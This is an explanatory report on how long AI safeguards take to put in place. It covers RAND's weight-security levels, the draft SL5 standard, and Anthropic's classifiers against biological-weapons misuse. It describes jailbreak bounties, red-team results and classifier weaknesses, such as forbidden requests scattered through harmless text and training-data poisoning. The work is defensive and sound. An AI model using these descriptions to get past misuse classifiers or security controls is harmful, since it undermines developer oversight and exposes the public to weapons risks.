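# How Long Different AI Safeguards Take to Put in Place

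## What counts as the preparation time of a safeguard

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps a capable AI model from causing serious harm. Some safeguards are software, such as a filter that stops a model from answering questions about making a virus. Others are guarded buildings, laws, or government institutes that test models. These safeguards take very different amounts of time to put in place. The US research organisation RAND (2024) gave five years as an example of how long defences against the most capable states might take. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it improved one of its filters in under three weeks.

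A developer or government that expects a dangerous capability by a certain date needs to know which safeguards can wait until the last month and which have to be started years ahead. The two figures above are a poor guide to this because they measure different things. RAND forecast how long it would take to build something that nobody had yet built, while Anthropic reported a change to something that was already running.

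### The safeguards and what triggers them

Most of what makes an AI model valuable or dangerous is in its *model weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's restrictions. According to RAND, a thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, and might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Guarding the weights does not stop a customer from getting the model's help with a weapon. For that, developers use *refusal training*, which trains the main model to decline dangerous requests, and *misuse classifiers*, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block or reroute dangerous ones. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology question triggers the classifier on Claude Fable 5, the system passes the question to a less capable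 model. Because the classifier is separate, a developer can retrain it without changing the main model.

A *dangerous capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government says it needs stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition of a threshold as "a prespecified level of AI capability" that signals higher risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

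Companies set out their thresholds in *company safety frameworks*, documents that describe how they will test models for severe risks and what protection they will add when a model reaches a threshold. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such documents at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies keep revising them, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is already at version 3.1. The talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* treats such commitments as a roadmap of the protections a firm needs by the time each capability arrives. To use the roadmap, the firm also has to know how long each protection takes to put in place.

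### From decision to working protection

*Preparation time* is the time from the decision to build a safeguard until it works in practice. It can include research, design, building or procurement, testing, adoption and enforcement, though few safeguards need all six.

Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of RAND's five security levels, requires several kinds of preparation. A system at this level should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the work involved. Reliable detection of malicious material in incoming data is still a research problem. Chips need security features that take years to develop, and an AI company has to approach the chip maker before the architecture is settled, because it cannot influence the design afterwards. The buildings have to follow US government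 rules for rooms that hold classified information. Testers then have to attack the finished system to see whether its defences hold. AI companies also have to adopt the standard before it can protect anything, just as a legal duty does little until an authority can enforce it.

These stages overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the total time. *Appendix IV* of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) guide to project schedules gives the example of the last six jobs in a new house: setting the electricity, gas and water meters, then testing the wiring, the furnace and the plumbing. The jobs would take eight days one after another, but they take three when the trades work side by side. The finish date depends on the longest chain of jobs that must be done in order. The furnace test can slip by a day without changing that date, while a one-day slip in the plumbing test delays the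 whole house. Similarly, extra software engineers will not bring SL5 forward if the company is waiting for a building.

### When the clock starts and stops

Two people can look at the same records and disagree about how long a safeguard took, because one starts counting when somebody first proposed it and the other when an organisation decided to build it or found the money. The version history of Anthropic's safety framework (Anthropic, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The first version took effect in September 2023. In October 2024 the company wrote that its teams were "currently developing and building" the stronger protections it calls ASL-3. If we count from the date the policy took effect, preparation had already taken almost thirteen months by then.

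The end of the preparation time is no easier to define than the start. It could be the announcement, the day a rule gains legal force, or the day somebody demonstrates an effect, and these can be far apart. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of one security goal. It had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices. But it had mostly left physical security aside and had only begun to put the necessary controls into production, so the protection was still some way off.

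The preparation time also depends on what it means for a safeguard to work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, and narrowed it afterwards. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. The classifier worked at launch if it only had to stop misuse. If it also had to avoid blocking legitimate questions, it started working for students and doctors some weeks later, and still did not work for professional biologists in August 2026.

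Each case in the following sections has an earliest and a latest defensible date for both its start and its finish. The shortest preparation time runs from the latest start to the earliest finish, and the longest from the earliest start to the latest finish. Suppose an official proposes a safeguard in January 2020 and a ministry funds it in January 2021. It enters service in January 2023, and outside testers confirm in January 2024 that it works. Its preparation time is between two and four years.

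A *first build*, which creates a new type of safeguard, should also be distinguished from a *revision*, which adapts an existing one. To revise the Fable 5 biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, asked experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. It did not have to invent the classifier or work out how to run one on live traffic. The three weeks at the start of this section were for a revision and RAND's five years were for a first build, so part of the gap comes from that difference rather than from software being quicker than security.

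*Activation time*, which is shorter again, is the time needed to switch on a safeguard whose slow parts are already in place. The SL5 Task Force, the industry group behind the draft standard, wants AI companies to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of activating SL5 within six months of choosing to. Six months is realistic only for a company that already has the buildings, chips and vetted staff, so planners can't wait for an emergency to start preparing. Thiergart and colleagues devoted their first draft to those items because companies can't add them at short notice.

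### Counting back from the date of need

The *latest start date* follows by subtraction:

**latest start date = date needed − preparation time**

Project planners have long used the same rule. GAO calculates a job's late start as its late finish minus its duration, plus one day because it counts whole working days. In round numbers:

Needed by January 2030, takes five years: start by January 2025.  
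Needed by January 2030, takes one month: start by December 2029.

The first of those dates has already passed. Anyone who still wants the five-year safeguard must finish it faster, accept a cruder one, or delay the date when it is needed. Companies have some power to delay that date because they decide when to train and release a model. METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment when protections are not ready, and eight set conditions for halting development.

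A safeguard is often needed earlier than it seems. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" threshold must have safeguards against misuse before release, but it must have suitable security controls while it is still in development. Protection for the model's weights is therefore due before the misuse classifier, and it also takes longer to build. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about policy: security measures should respond to demonstrations of a capability, which may come well before its wide use. In cryptography, Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that organisations must replace today's public-key encryption before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still where secrets have to last, since an eavesdropper can store messages now and read them later.

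It isn't always clear when a model has crossed a threshold. Most of Anthropic's thresholds had no numerical definition when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded them. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed one threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. To decide when to start work on a safeguard, a cautious planner will subtract the longest defensible preparation time from the earliest date the safeguard could plausibly be needed.

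A safeguard started after its latest start date will be late, but people may still be protected in the meantime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) compares the time between deployments of important capability changes with the time needed to assess them and respond. Even when the response takes longer, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold the model back. In the paper's model, the gap between capability and control widens only while capability grows faster than control.

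### Estimates, plans and completed histories

Figures for preparation time come from expert estimates, from plans with target dates and from completed histories.

The five-year figure is a rough expert estimate, which RAND introduces with "e.g." The researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security officials and senior staff of leading AI companies, and warned that not every expert backed every conclusion. The experts also agreed less about what the most capable attackers can do than about weaker ones, and the long estimates are for defences against the most capable attackers. Such a figure is precise enough to distinguish years from months, but too rough to distinguish four years from six.

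A target date in a plan may reflect when somebody needs the safeguard rather than how long the work takes, even though plans look more exact. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, said the group aimed to make SL5 possible within three years, and then said that it "needs to happen in one to two years". The shorter figure was based on how soon human-level AI might arrive, not on how long the work would take, so it does not contradict RAND's figure of five years.

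People also tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, though not how long other people's will, as Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They picture the plan going well and pay little attention to how earlier tasks went. To correct for this, HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, recommends in its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* adding 10 to 54 per cent to the planned duration of equipment and development projects, and 2 to 39 per cent for non-standard buildings. With the equipment figures, a three-year plan for secure hardware would become roughly 40 to 55 months. The percentages come from a 2002 review of large British public projects, so they are a rough correction for AI hardware at best.

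Work on Anthropic's roadmap has run both behind and ahead of schedule. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase of its long-range security projects from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for other security work. It finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards more than two months ahead of its 1 January 2027 target.

The best evidence of how long a safeguard takes to prepare comes from completed projects. Forecasters correct plans by checking them against how comparable past projects went, a method called reference class forecasting, which Homes England, the English housing agency, describes. Few such histories exist for AI safeguards, and they lean towards quick work because a five-year project that began in 2024 cannot have finished yet. Much of the information also comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders can check the date of a government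 order or a product's return, but they can rarely tell when the engineers started.

Old histories may also mislead because AI is shortening some of the steps. Anthropic compared its automated attack system with its public bounties, which paid people to break its biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. The length of a testing stage in early 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to how long testing the next classifier will take, but these results are not evidence about how fast a contractor can construct a secure building.

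## Protecting model weights from state attackers

How long it takes to protect model weights depends on who is trying to steal them. Within a year, a company can do a lot to protect them from criminals. No company can yet keep out a powerful state that has made the theft a priority, and estimates of how long it would take to reach that level of security range from about two to five years.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

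In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted cyber operations into five classes by money, skills, staff and existing access. It defined one security level for each class. For example, a system at Security Level 3 (SL3) can probably stop attackers of the third class and any weaker ones. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
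|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
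| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The same intelligence agency can belong to the fourth class or the fifth, depending on how highly it prioritizes getting the weights. Thiergart and colleagues compare a top-priority operation to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. These people might work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and use access their state has built up over decades.

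RAND compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, to decide which defences belong at which level. It included a method if there was evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented expected it to emerge, or if several experts reported attacks that had never become public. The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. They corrected the draft scores and debated them in workshops, and the final scores are rough averages. RAND put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the matching attack. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against them.

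The experts scored attacks, though, and not the time that defences take. RAND's two time estimates each cover a whole group of measures.

### One year for the urgent measures, perhaps five for the rest

RAND listed eight urgent measures and judged that a company could achieve most of them within about a year if it prioritised them. Seven mostly concern software, permissions and staff, which a company can change without waiting for anyone else. RAND advised companies to write a security plan aimed at weight theft, move all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, and harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the weights. It also advised them to run a programme against insider threats, build several layers of defence, and hire outside testers who can realistically imitate the attackers. The eighth measure, *confidential computing*,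 protects the weights even while a chip is using them. RAND considered it harder than the others, and in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production.

RAND gave three examples of the defences that might take five years: a physical limit on how fast data can leave the devices that hold the weights, a completely isolated network for training and research, and a new kind of hardware modelled on the hardware security module. Banks and others use these sealed modules to work with secret keys without ever releasing them. An AI version would answer questions without releasing the weights.

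These five years cover development, implementation and deployment, but not novel research, because RAND excluded measures from its SL5 list if they required such research or might prove infeasible. If SL5 also needs a research breakthrough, five years could be too short.

The one-year and five-year periods can overlap. RAND generally advises companies to get one level working well before they spend money on the next. But a company that has to climb several levels within a few years should identify the slow measures at the higher levels, such as moving to a different building if it needs one, and start them before it finishes SL3.

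### The slow parts of SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Although the draft covers only the slow work, it gives hardly any lead times more exact than "years", and it gives no control a number of months. Planners can learn from it which jobs are slow and what each one has to wait for, but they will have to get the durations from builders and chip makers.

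**Shielded facilities.** Any computer with a network path to the protected models must be in what the draft calls a Red Zone. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows, and people enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors. The shell also blocks radio waves, because a state can extract information from the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. Racks that process the most sensitive models need further shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. These rules apply to offices as well as data centres, so researchers in San Francisco would need a Red Zone in their office to work on the network.

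The draft includes no construction time for any of this. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to design the shielding into the structure as far as practicable, and the fences and guarded areas around a Red Zone affect the choice of site. A company that leaves this until its data centre is full of chips would have to rebuild around working machines or start again somewhere else. Companies also can't be sure yet what to build, because the Task Force hasn't settled whether the weights need their own rack, room or building, or whether every shielded rack needs the full 100 decibels. A company could wait for the final specification to avoid building to the wrong one, but it would lose the time that the early draft was supposed to save.

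**Chips.** An AI chip usually gets its work from a host computer, and an attacker who controls the host may be able to read the chip's memory. An SL5 chip has to block the host from reading its memory, whatever software the host is running. The chip receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, and encrypts the results before they reach the host. It must also encrypt its traffic with neighbouring chips, run only signed code, and prove its identity with a key that the manufacturer built in. It should detect if someone opens it, and perhaps erase its secrets in response.

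Current products do part of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can isolate their memory, but this depends on a protected area in the host's processor, and the commercial products aren't meant to resist physical attacks. Chip makers have to build in the missing features before *tapeout*, when they send the finished design to be manufactured, because a software update can't add them afterwards.

An attacker might smuggle data out by combining operations that are each permitted on their own. Chip makers could prevent this with firmware that checks the order of operations. An AI company could also prevent it without the chip maker's help, by restricting its chips to a set of bundled operations that it has verified cannot leak data, but this may complicate the company's own software. The draft describes no such substitute for the other missing features, and Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable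 chips will be available in time for deployment as an open question.

**Isolated networks.** The SL5 network is *air-gapped*, meaning it has no connection to the outside world. It contains Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the systems that work directly with the weights. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave an enclave. This works because weights are enormous and most useful outputs are small. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabit per second, copying them would take about six months, while the same link could carry some 20,000 words of text every second. The limit slows a theft even if nobody notices it. It fails if the company has to set it high to send out enough legitimate data. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet proposed a figure for the limit.

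The network will probably take longer to put in place than the limiting device, for which the draft sets no lead time, because the network changes how a company does research. All code must pass tests and be signed before it runs inside an enclave, so nobody can write and run code there interactively. Each enclave must fit in one building, and larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. Companies that train one model across several sites might have to stop, or find a method that works with a daily delivery of disks. If they learn this in an emergency, they'll have to redesign their training methods and their security at the same time.

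**Staff.** The draft divides employees into five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Two of them must be present at all times. Candidates fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form, and for the top two levels the company also interviews them and their references. The company rescreens employees every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

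The draft gives no estimate of how long the first round of vetting takes. A company can grant provisional access in the meantime, with extra controls, so the interviews may not hold it up. The harder problem is that a private company can't investigate people as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against state attackers, and think companies may need classified contracts, information from the government, or a new law, which hiring more interviewers would not speed up. California and Illinois privacy laws may also make it difficult to monitor employees.

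**Supply chains.** An attacker who can alter a chip in the factory can install a back door that defeats every other protection. SL5 companies therefore have to know their suppliers, put security terms into contracts that also bind the suppliers' subcontractors, and inspect parts with X-rays and electrical tests. They can test a chip after delivery, but they can't supervise its manufacture by then, so the contracts have to be in place before production starts. Some trusted suppliers are available only to government contractors.

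Thiergart and colleagues count training data as part of the supply chain because an attacker can hide malicious content in it. No reliable detector for such content exists, so their draft recommends a fallback: hold all outside data in a physically separate area, screen it automatically and have people review whatever the software flags. The draft also recommends recording which version of the detector screened each item, so that companies can scan the data again when a better one is available. A company could set up this quarantine on a normal engineering schedule, but nobody can predict when a reliable detector will exist.

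### The plan for 2028 or 2029

The Task Force plans to have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029 and leave the last steps for a six-month activation, which separates the expense from the disruption to research. Shielded rooms and better chips cost money, but researchers can keep working much as before while others prepare them. Cutting the network off from the internet and escorting people around the building slows everybody down, so a company would rather delay those steps until it has a model valuable enough to justify them.

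It is less clear what companies would do in the six months, but they would presumably have to move the weights into the enclaves, disconnect the network, retrain staff and have testers attack the result. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the group, gives an activation time of three to six months, while the draft standard gives a single figure of six months. Both figures are goals, since no company has tried it.

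Preparation for the whole project could be counted from March 2025, when the Task Force began work, or from March 2026, when companies first had a draft to build from. If the option is ready between January 2028 and December 2029, preparation will have taken between about 22 months and almost five years, and activation could take up to six more months. The upper end is close to RAND's five years. Both ends assume that the group meets its target, which it has not yet done.

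The target may also be too late. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn more of its money from using its models internally, so it could better tolerate an isolated network, and foreign states would have strong reasons to steal from it. Anthropic says in its roadmap that its systems could plausibly fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. To finish by then, a 22-month effort would have had to start by spring 2025, and a five-year effort by early 2022, before RAND had published its study. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks automated AI research will likely arrive before SL5 on the default path.

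### Could a national programme go faster?

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, proposes that the US government run a national programme over two to three years. Nevo argues that companies won't do enough by themselves. If a foreign state plants a back door in a model for use in wartime, the company loses nothing in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security will also fall behind rivals that don't. At the time, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties.

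The White House would coordinate the programme. Government agencies would share anti-tampering technology that they have so far kept to themselves, help companies audit and formally verify their software, and attack important AI systems every quarter using methods a hostile state would use. The government would also own the secure data centres, and companies would help run them, much as contractors run the national laboratories.

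Two to three years looks short for all of this. For the data centre, Nevo wants a feasibility study, then small pilot facilities, and full-scale construction only after the pilots have succeeded. Full-scale construction would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo's minimum goal for new security hardware is Technology Readiness Level 5, which roughly means that engineers have tested the components in realistic conditions. A chip maker would still have to design them into a product and manufacture it. So the sprint could plausibly deliver tested components and a working pilot in three years, but probably not a large SL5 data centre full of SL5 chips.

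The pilots might be useful sooner than that. They would run finished models without training new ones, and Nevo suggests using them as emergency shelters for a model found to be dangerous only after training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that organisations can build such centres today with proven technology if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These conditions rule out most commercial uses, but a government that wants one protected copy of one model could accept them, and would then need fewer things that nobody has built yet.

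In 2025, Thiergart wanted SL5 within one to two years because of forecasts of AI progress. To meet that deadline on RAND's five-year timeline, work would have had to start in 2021 or 2022, three or four years earlier. On the Task Force's three-year plan, it would have had to start one or two years earlier. Nevo's sprint would also have missed the deadline, though by less, unless it started immediately and finished in two years.

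The three documents mention similar numbers of years, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because many of the same people were involved, so the estimates aren't independent. Nevo took part in two of them, and the acknowledgements of both RAND's study and the draft standard include Jason Clinton (Anthropic), Vijay Bolina (formerly of Google DeepMind) and Phil Venables (formerly of Google Cloud). These people are well placed to know how long the work takes.

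### Where the work stood in late 2026

In a 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4. The companies do not publish their levels, so this is an informed guess.

For a long time, AI data centres also had no common security standard. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on consultations with 21 experts, found no standard made specifically for them and recommended developing one in phases, starting from the best current practice. In July 2026 the US standards body NIST published a first draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats that the existing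 guidance misses.

This will help with the computers, but Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a separate initiative. Those areas include most of the slow parts of SL5. The draft is also a preliminary analysis meant to inform guidelines, so a company that wants to order a building still has to rely on the Task Force's document.

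Other standards are at an early stage. The programme for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND on a "RAND SL3 Standard". An SL3 standard would also be useful to companies aiming for SL5, because they need everything in SL3 first. The programme also lists a talk by Luis Cosio of the Task Force on "AI705", an adaptation of the government's rules for secure rooms to AI data centres. Four months earlier, the draft SL5 standard had raised the possibility that those rules would need updating.

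Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a broad list of security improvements to its internal systems by 1 July 2027. The public roadmap has redactions and does not tie the goal to one of RAND's levels, so outsiders can't work out how close it would bring the company to SL5. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of its data centres to the list, as it was building more of its own. The deadline is a few months after the earliest date Anthropic thinks its models might automate top-level research.

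The company has also tested network isolation, the most disruptive part of SL5. In May 2026 it wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. It still ran workloads in prototype environments to measure how much productivity would be lost. By October it had examined the systems that would take longest to adapt for air-gapped work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It has not published the productivity figures, which would be valuable to other companies because one of the main disagreements among experts is how disruptive isolation would be.

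In a second project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. During the project it also began signing all the text passing through its internal systems, which has already caught one rare and harmless fault. The work was done within about six months because it was software on the company's own machines. It helps to show that nobody has swapped or altered a model, which is a different problem from theft.

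Even a company that met all its goals would need help to reach SL5, the top level. In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that achieving all of it would probably take help from the national security community. The preparation time therefore includes the time a government takes to decide to help, which none of the estimates lists separately.

A state might not need the weights if it can steal the techniques that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways of stealing these techniques. An engineer can explain a technique in a conversation, so limiting bandwidth does little to protect it. The best defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it, but this hinders research more than guarding a file does. The paper reaches the same conclusion about timing: companies that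 might one day need the top levels should identify the measures that take longest, including buildings, staff programmes and supply chain checks, and plan for them now.

### Experts disagree about how much is enough

All of these dates rest on the assumption that SL5 is necessary and would work. The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, and differed over details of SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about the basics. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state.

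These views lead to very different start dates. If SL3 is enough, a company might need only a year or two, and it could wait until a dangerous capability was fairly close. If no level of security is enough, starting earlier would not solve the problem, and the company would have to consider whether to create such weights at all. The five-year project makes sense for people who believe SL3 would fail but SL5 would at least make theft much harder.

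The experts argued most about measures that would hurt productivity. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also had a "heated debate" about limits on output. Some thought the limits would be an excellent defence and barely disturb legitimate work, while others thought they would seriously harm that work without stopping thieves. Trials like Anthropic's can settle part of this, because a company can measure how much slower its researchers become, but it is much harder to measure whether a state would have got in.

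If planners knew which measures provide most of the protection, they could build those first and skip the rest in an emergency. The experts agreed even less about this than about what belonged on the lists, but they overwhelmingly agreed on two priorities: modern, well-run security infrastructure and confidential computing. A company can start on both before deciding about SL5.

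## The first classifiers against biological weapons misuse

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised stronger protection against customers who want a model's help with a weapon. It turned this protection on 20 months later, when it launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. That is much less time than the estimates for SL5. By the launch, the company could retrain one of its misuse classifiers in under an hour, so most of the 20 months must have gone to other work.

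### Twenty months from promise to launch

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would apply its ASL-3 protections to any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. World-class experts would have to attack the model and fail to get seriously dangerous help. Automated detectors would back up refusal training, and the company would fix new weaknesses promptly, for example within half the time it would take someone to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic said it was already preparing these measures, and correctly guessed that they might become relevant "in the next year or two".

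By October 2024, Anthropic had a design with four layers: controls on who got access, classifiers that would check requests and answers in real time, slower classifiers that would check the answers afterwards, and patches for any weakness that turned up. Anthropic had also started paying outsiders to attack prototypes, and it published the research in January 2025.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, fell short of the ASL-3 threshold but had improved on tests related to biological weapons. As Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, the company then decided to protect its next top model whether or not the model turned out to need it, because it wanted to be ready early and expected to need practice. Tests for dangerous capabilities take longer as models get closer to a threshold, and when Opus 4 launched, Anthropic still hadn't determined whether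 the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Without finished safeguards, the company would have had to delay the model or release it without protections it might have needed.

Preparation took 20 months if counted from the policy, or seven if counted from the October 2024 design. Seven is surely too few, because work had begun before that design. The three months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 are closer to an activation time, since the prototypes already existed.

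The safeguards Anthropic finished in May 2025 were also narrower than those it had first promised. The 2023 policy required expert testing on cybersecurity as well as on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, and those for hacking requests came later. Anthropic had also changed the standard to robustness against "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which it interpreted as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Someone who holds the company to its original promise could argue that the safeguards were still incomplete after the launch.

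### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the method. A developer starts by writing a *constitution*, a plain-language list of what people may and may not get from the model. For chemical weapons, the list permits topics such as high-school chemistry and common medications, and forbids topics such as obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. It includes permitted topics because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples tends to block harmless questions on the same subject. For Opus 4, Anthropic added a middle category of uses that might be legitimate but are also relevant to building a weapon.

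A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of questions and answers for each category. Software translates and rephrases them, and disguises some with known *jailbreaks*, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. Another model generates new jailbreaks. The developer also adds harmless conversations so that the classifiers learn what normal use looks like.

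The developer uses all this to train two classifiers, which are also language models. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it, and after every *token* (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate goes above a threshold, the answer is cut off.

The system can't restart an answer it has stopped, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on that alone can be unstable, because the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture:

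**p = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far**

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 when training is three-quarters complete, so the classifier first learns from every token and then gradually adapts to how the developer will use it.

Next, the developer has to choose the thresholds. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also turns away more students. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the model's refusal rate on a set of harmless multi-turn conversations.

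Once the system is live, the developer keeps looking for attacks that get through. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), slower and more accurate classifiers review the traffic afterwards, and outsiders can earn up to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak. Contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login keys. Some vetted customers can use the model without the real-time classifiers, so their keys would be valuable to attackers.

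### What the tests found

The first prototype was very hard to break but not commercially usable. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that works on nearly every question in a subject, and try it on ten questions about weapons. The company offered up to $15,000 for a success. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

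A language model graded the answers against lists of details that an unrestricted model would give. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unrestricted model. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When the grading required full detail, the best attacker passed on six questions across all attempts combined. One report seemed to succeed completely because of a programming error that tests of the classifier alone would have missed. The system went on sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

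The same prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, with a longer list of permitted topics, more varied training data, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. Out of 5,000 real conversations, it refused 19 more than the model would have without classifiers, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7 per cent. It blocked over 95 per cent of a set of automated attacks that differed from those in its training data, compared with 14 per cent when the model had only refusal training.

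These two sets of results are for different systems, though. People had attacked the version that refused almost half of all requests, while the practical version had faced only automated attacks, and only on chemical weapons. Davies (2025), who leads the safeguards team at the UK institute that tests AI models, called this progress in a February 2025 talk, *Safeguards in 2025+*, but pointed out that nobody had deployed it, perhaps because of the cost.

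Anthropic later held a public challenge on chemical weapons with another version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. They each took at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, so skilled people could break the system with roughly a week of full-time work. The four usually got less detailed answers than an unrestricted model would give, partly because they moved on as soon as an answer passed.

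Anthropic relied more on automated tests for the biology classifiers on Opus 4 before the launch. The classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of 10,000 disguised requests. These requests were the same 25 questions disguised in many different ways, so the test covered little biology.

A classifier that misses some harmful requests can still make a long project much harder. Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, as the best attacker did in the first test. If a weapon takes ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation treats the steps as independent, and a real attacker could try again or look up a missing step elsewhere.

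### A cheaper system in January 2026

Eight months after the launch, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, and they could get answers that looked innocent to the output classifier because it did not see the request. A classifier that read the request and answer together did better but cost 50 per cent more to run.

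To reduce the compute needed, Cunningham and colleagues put a *linear probe* in front of the full classifier. The main model computes large sets of internal numbers as it writes, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the text is harmful. This takes almost no extra compute. The probe checks all the traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to the classifier. For those cases, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

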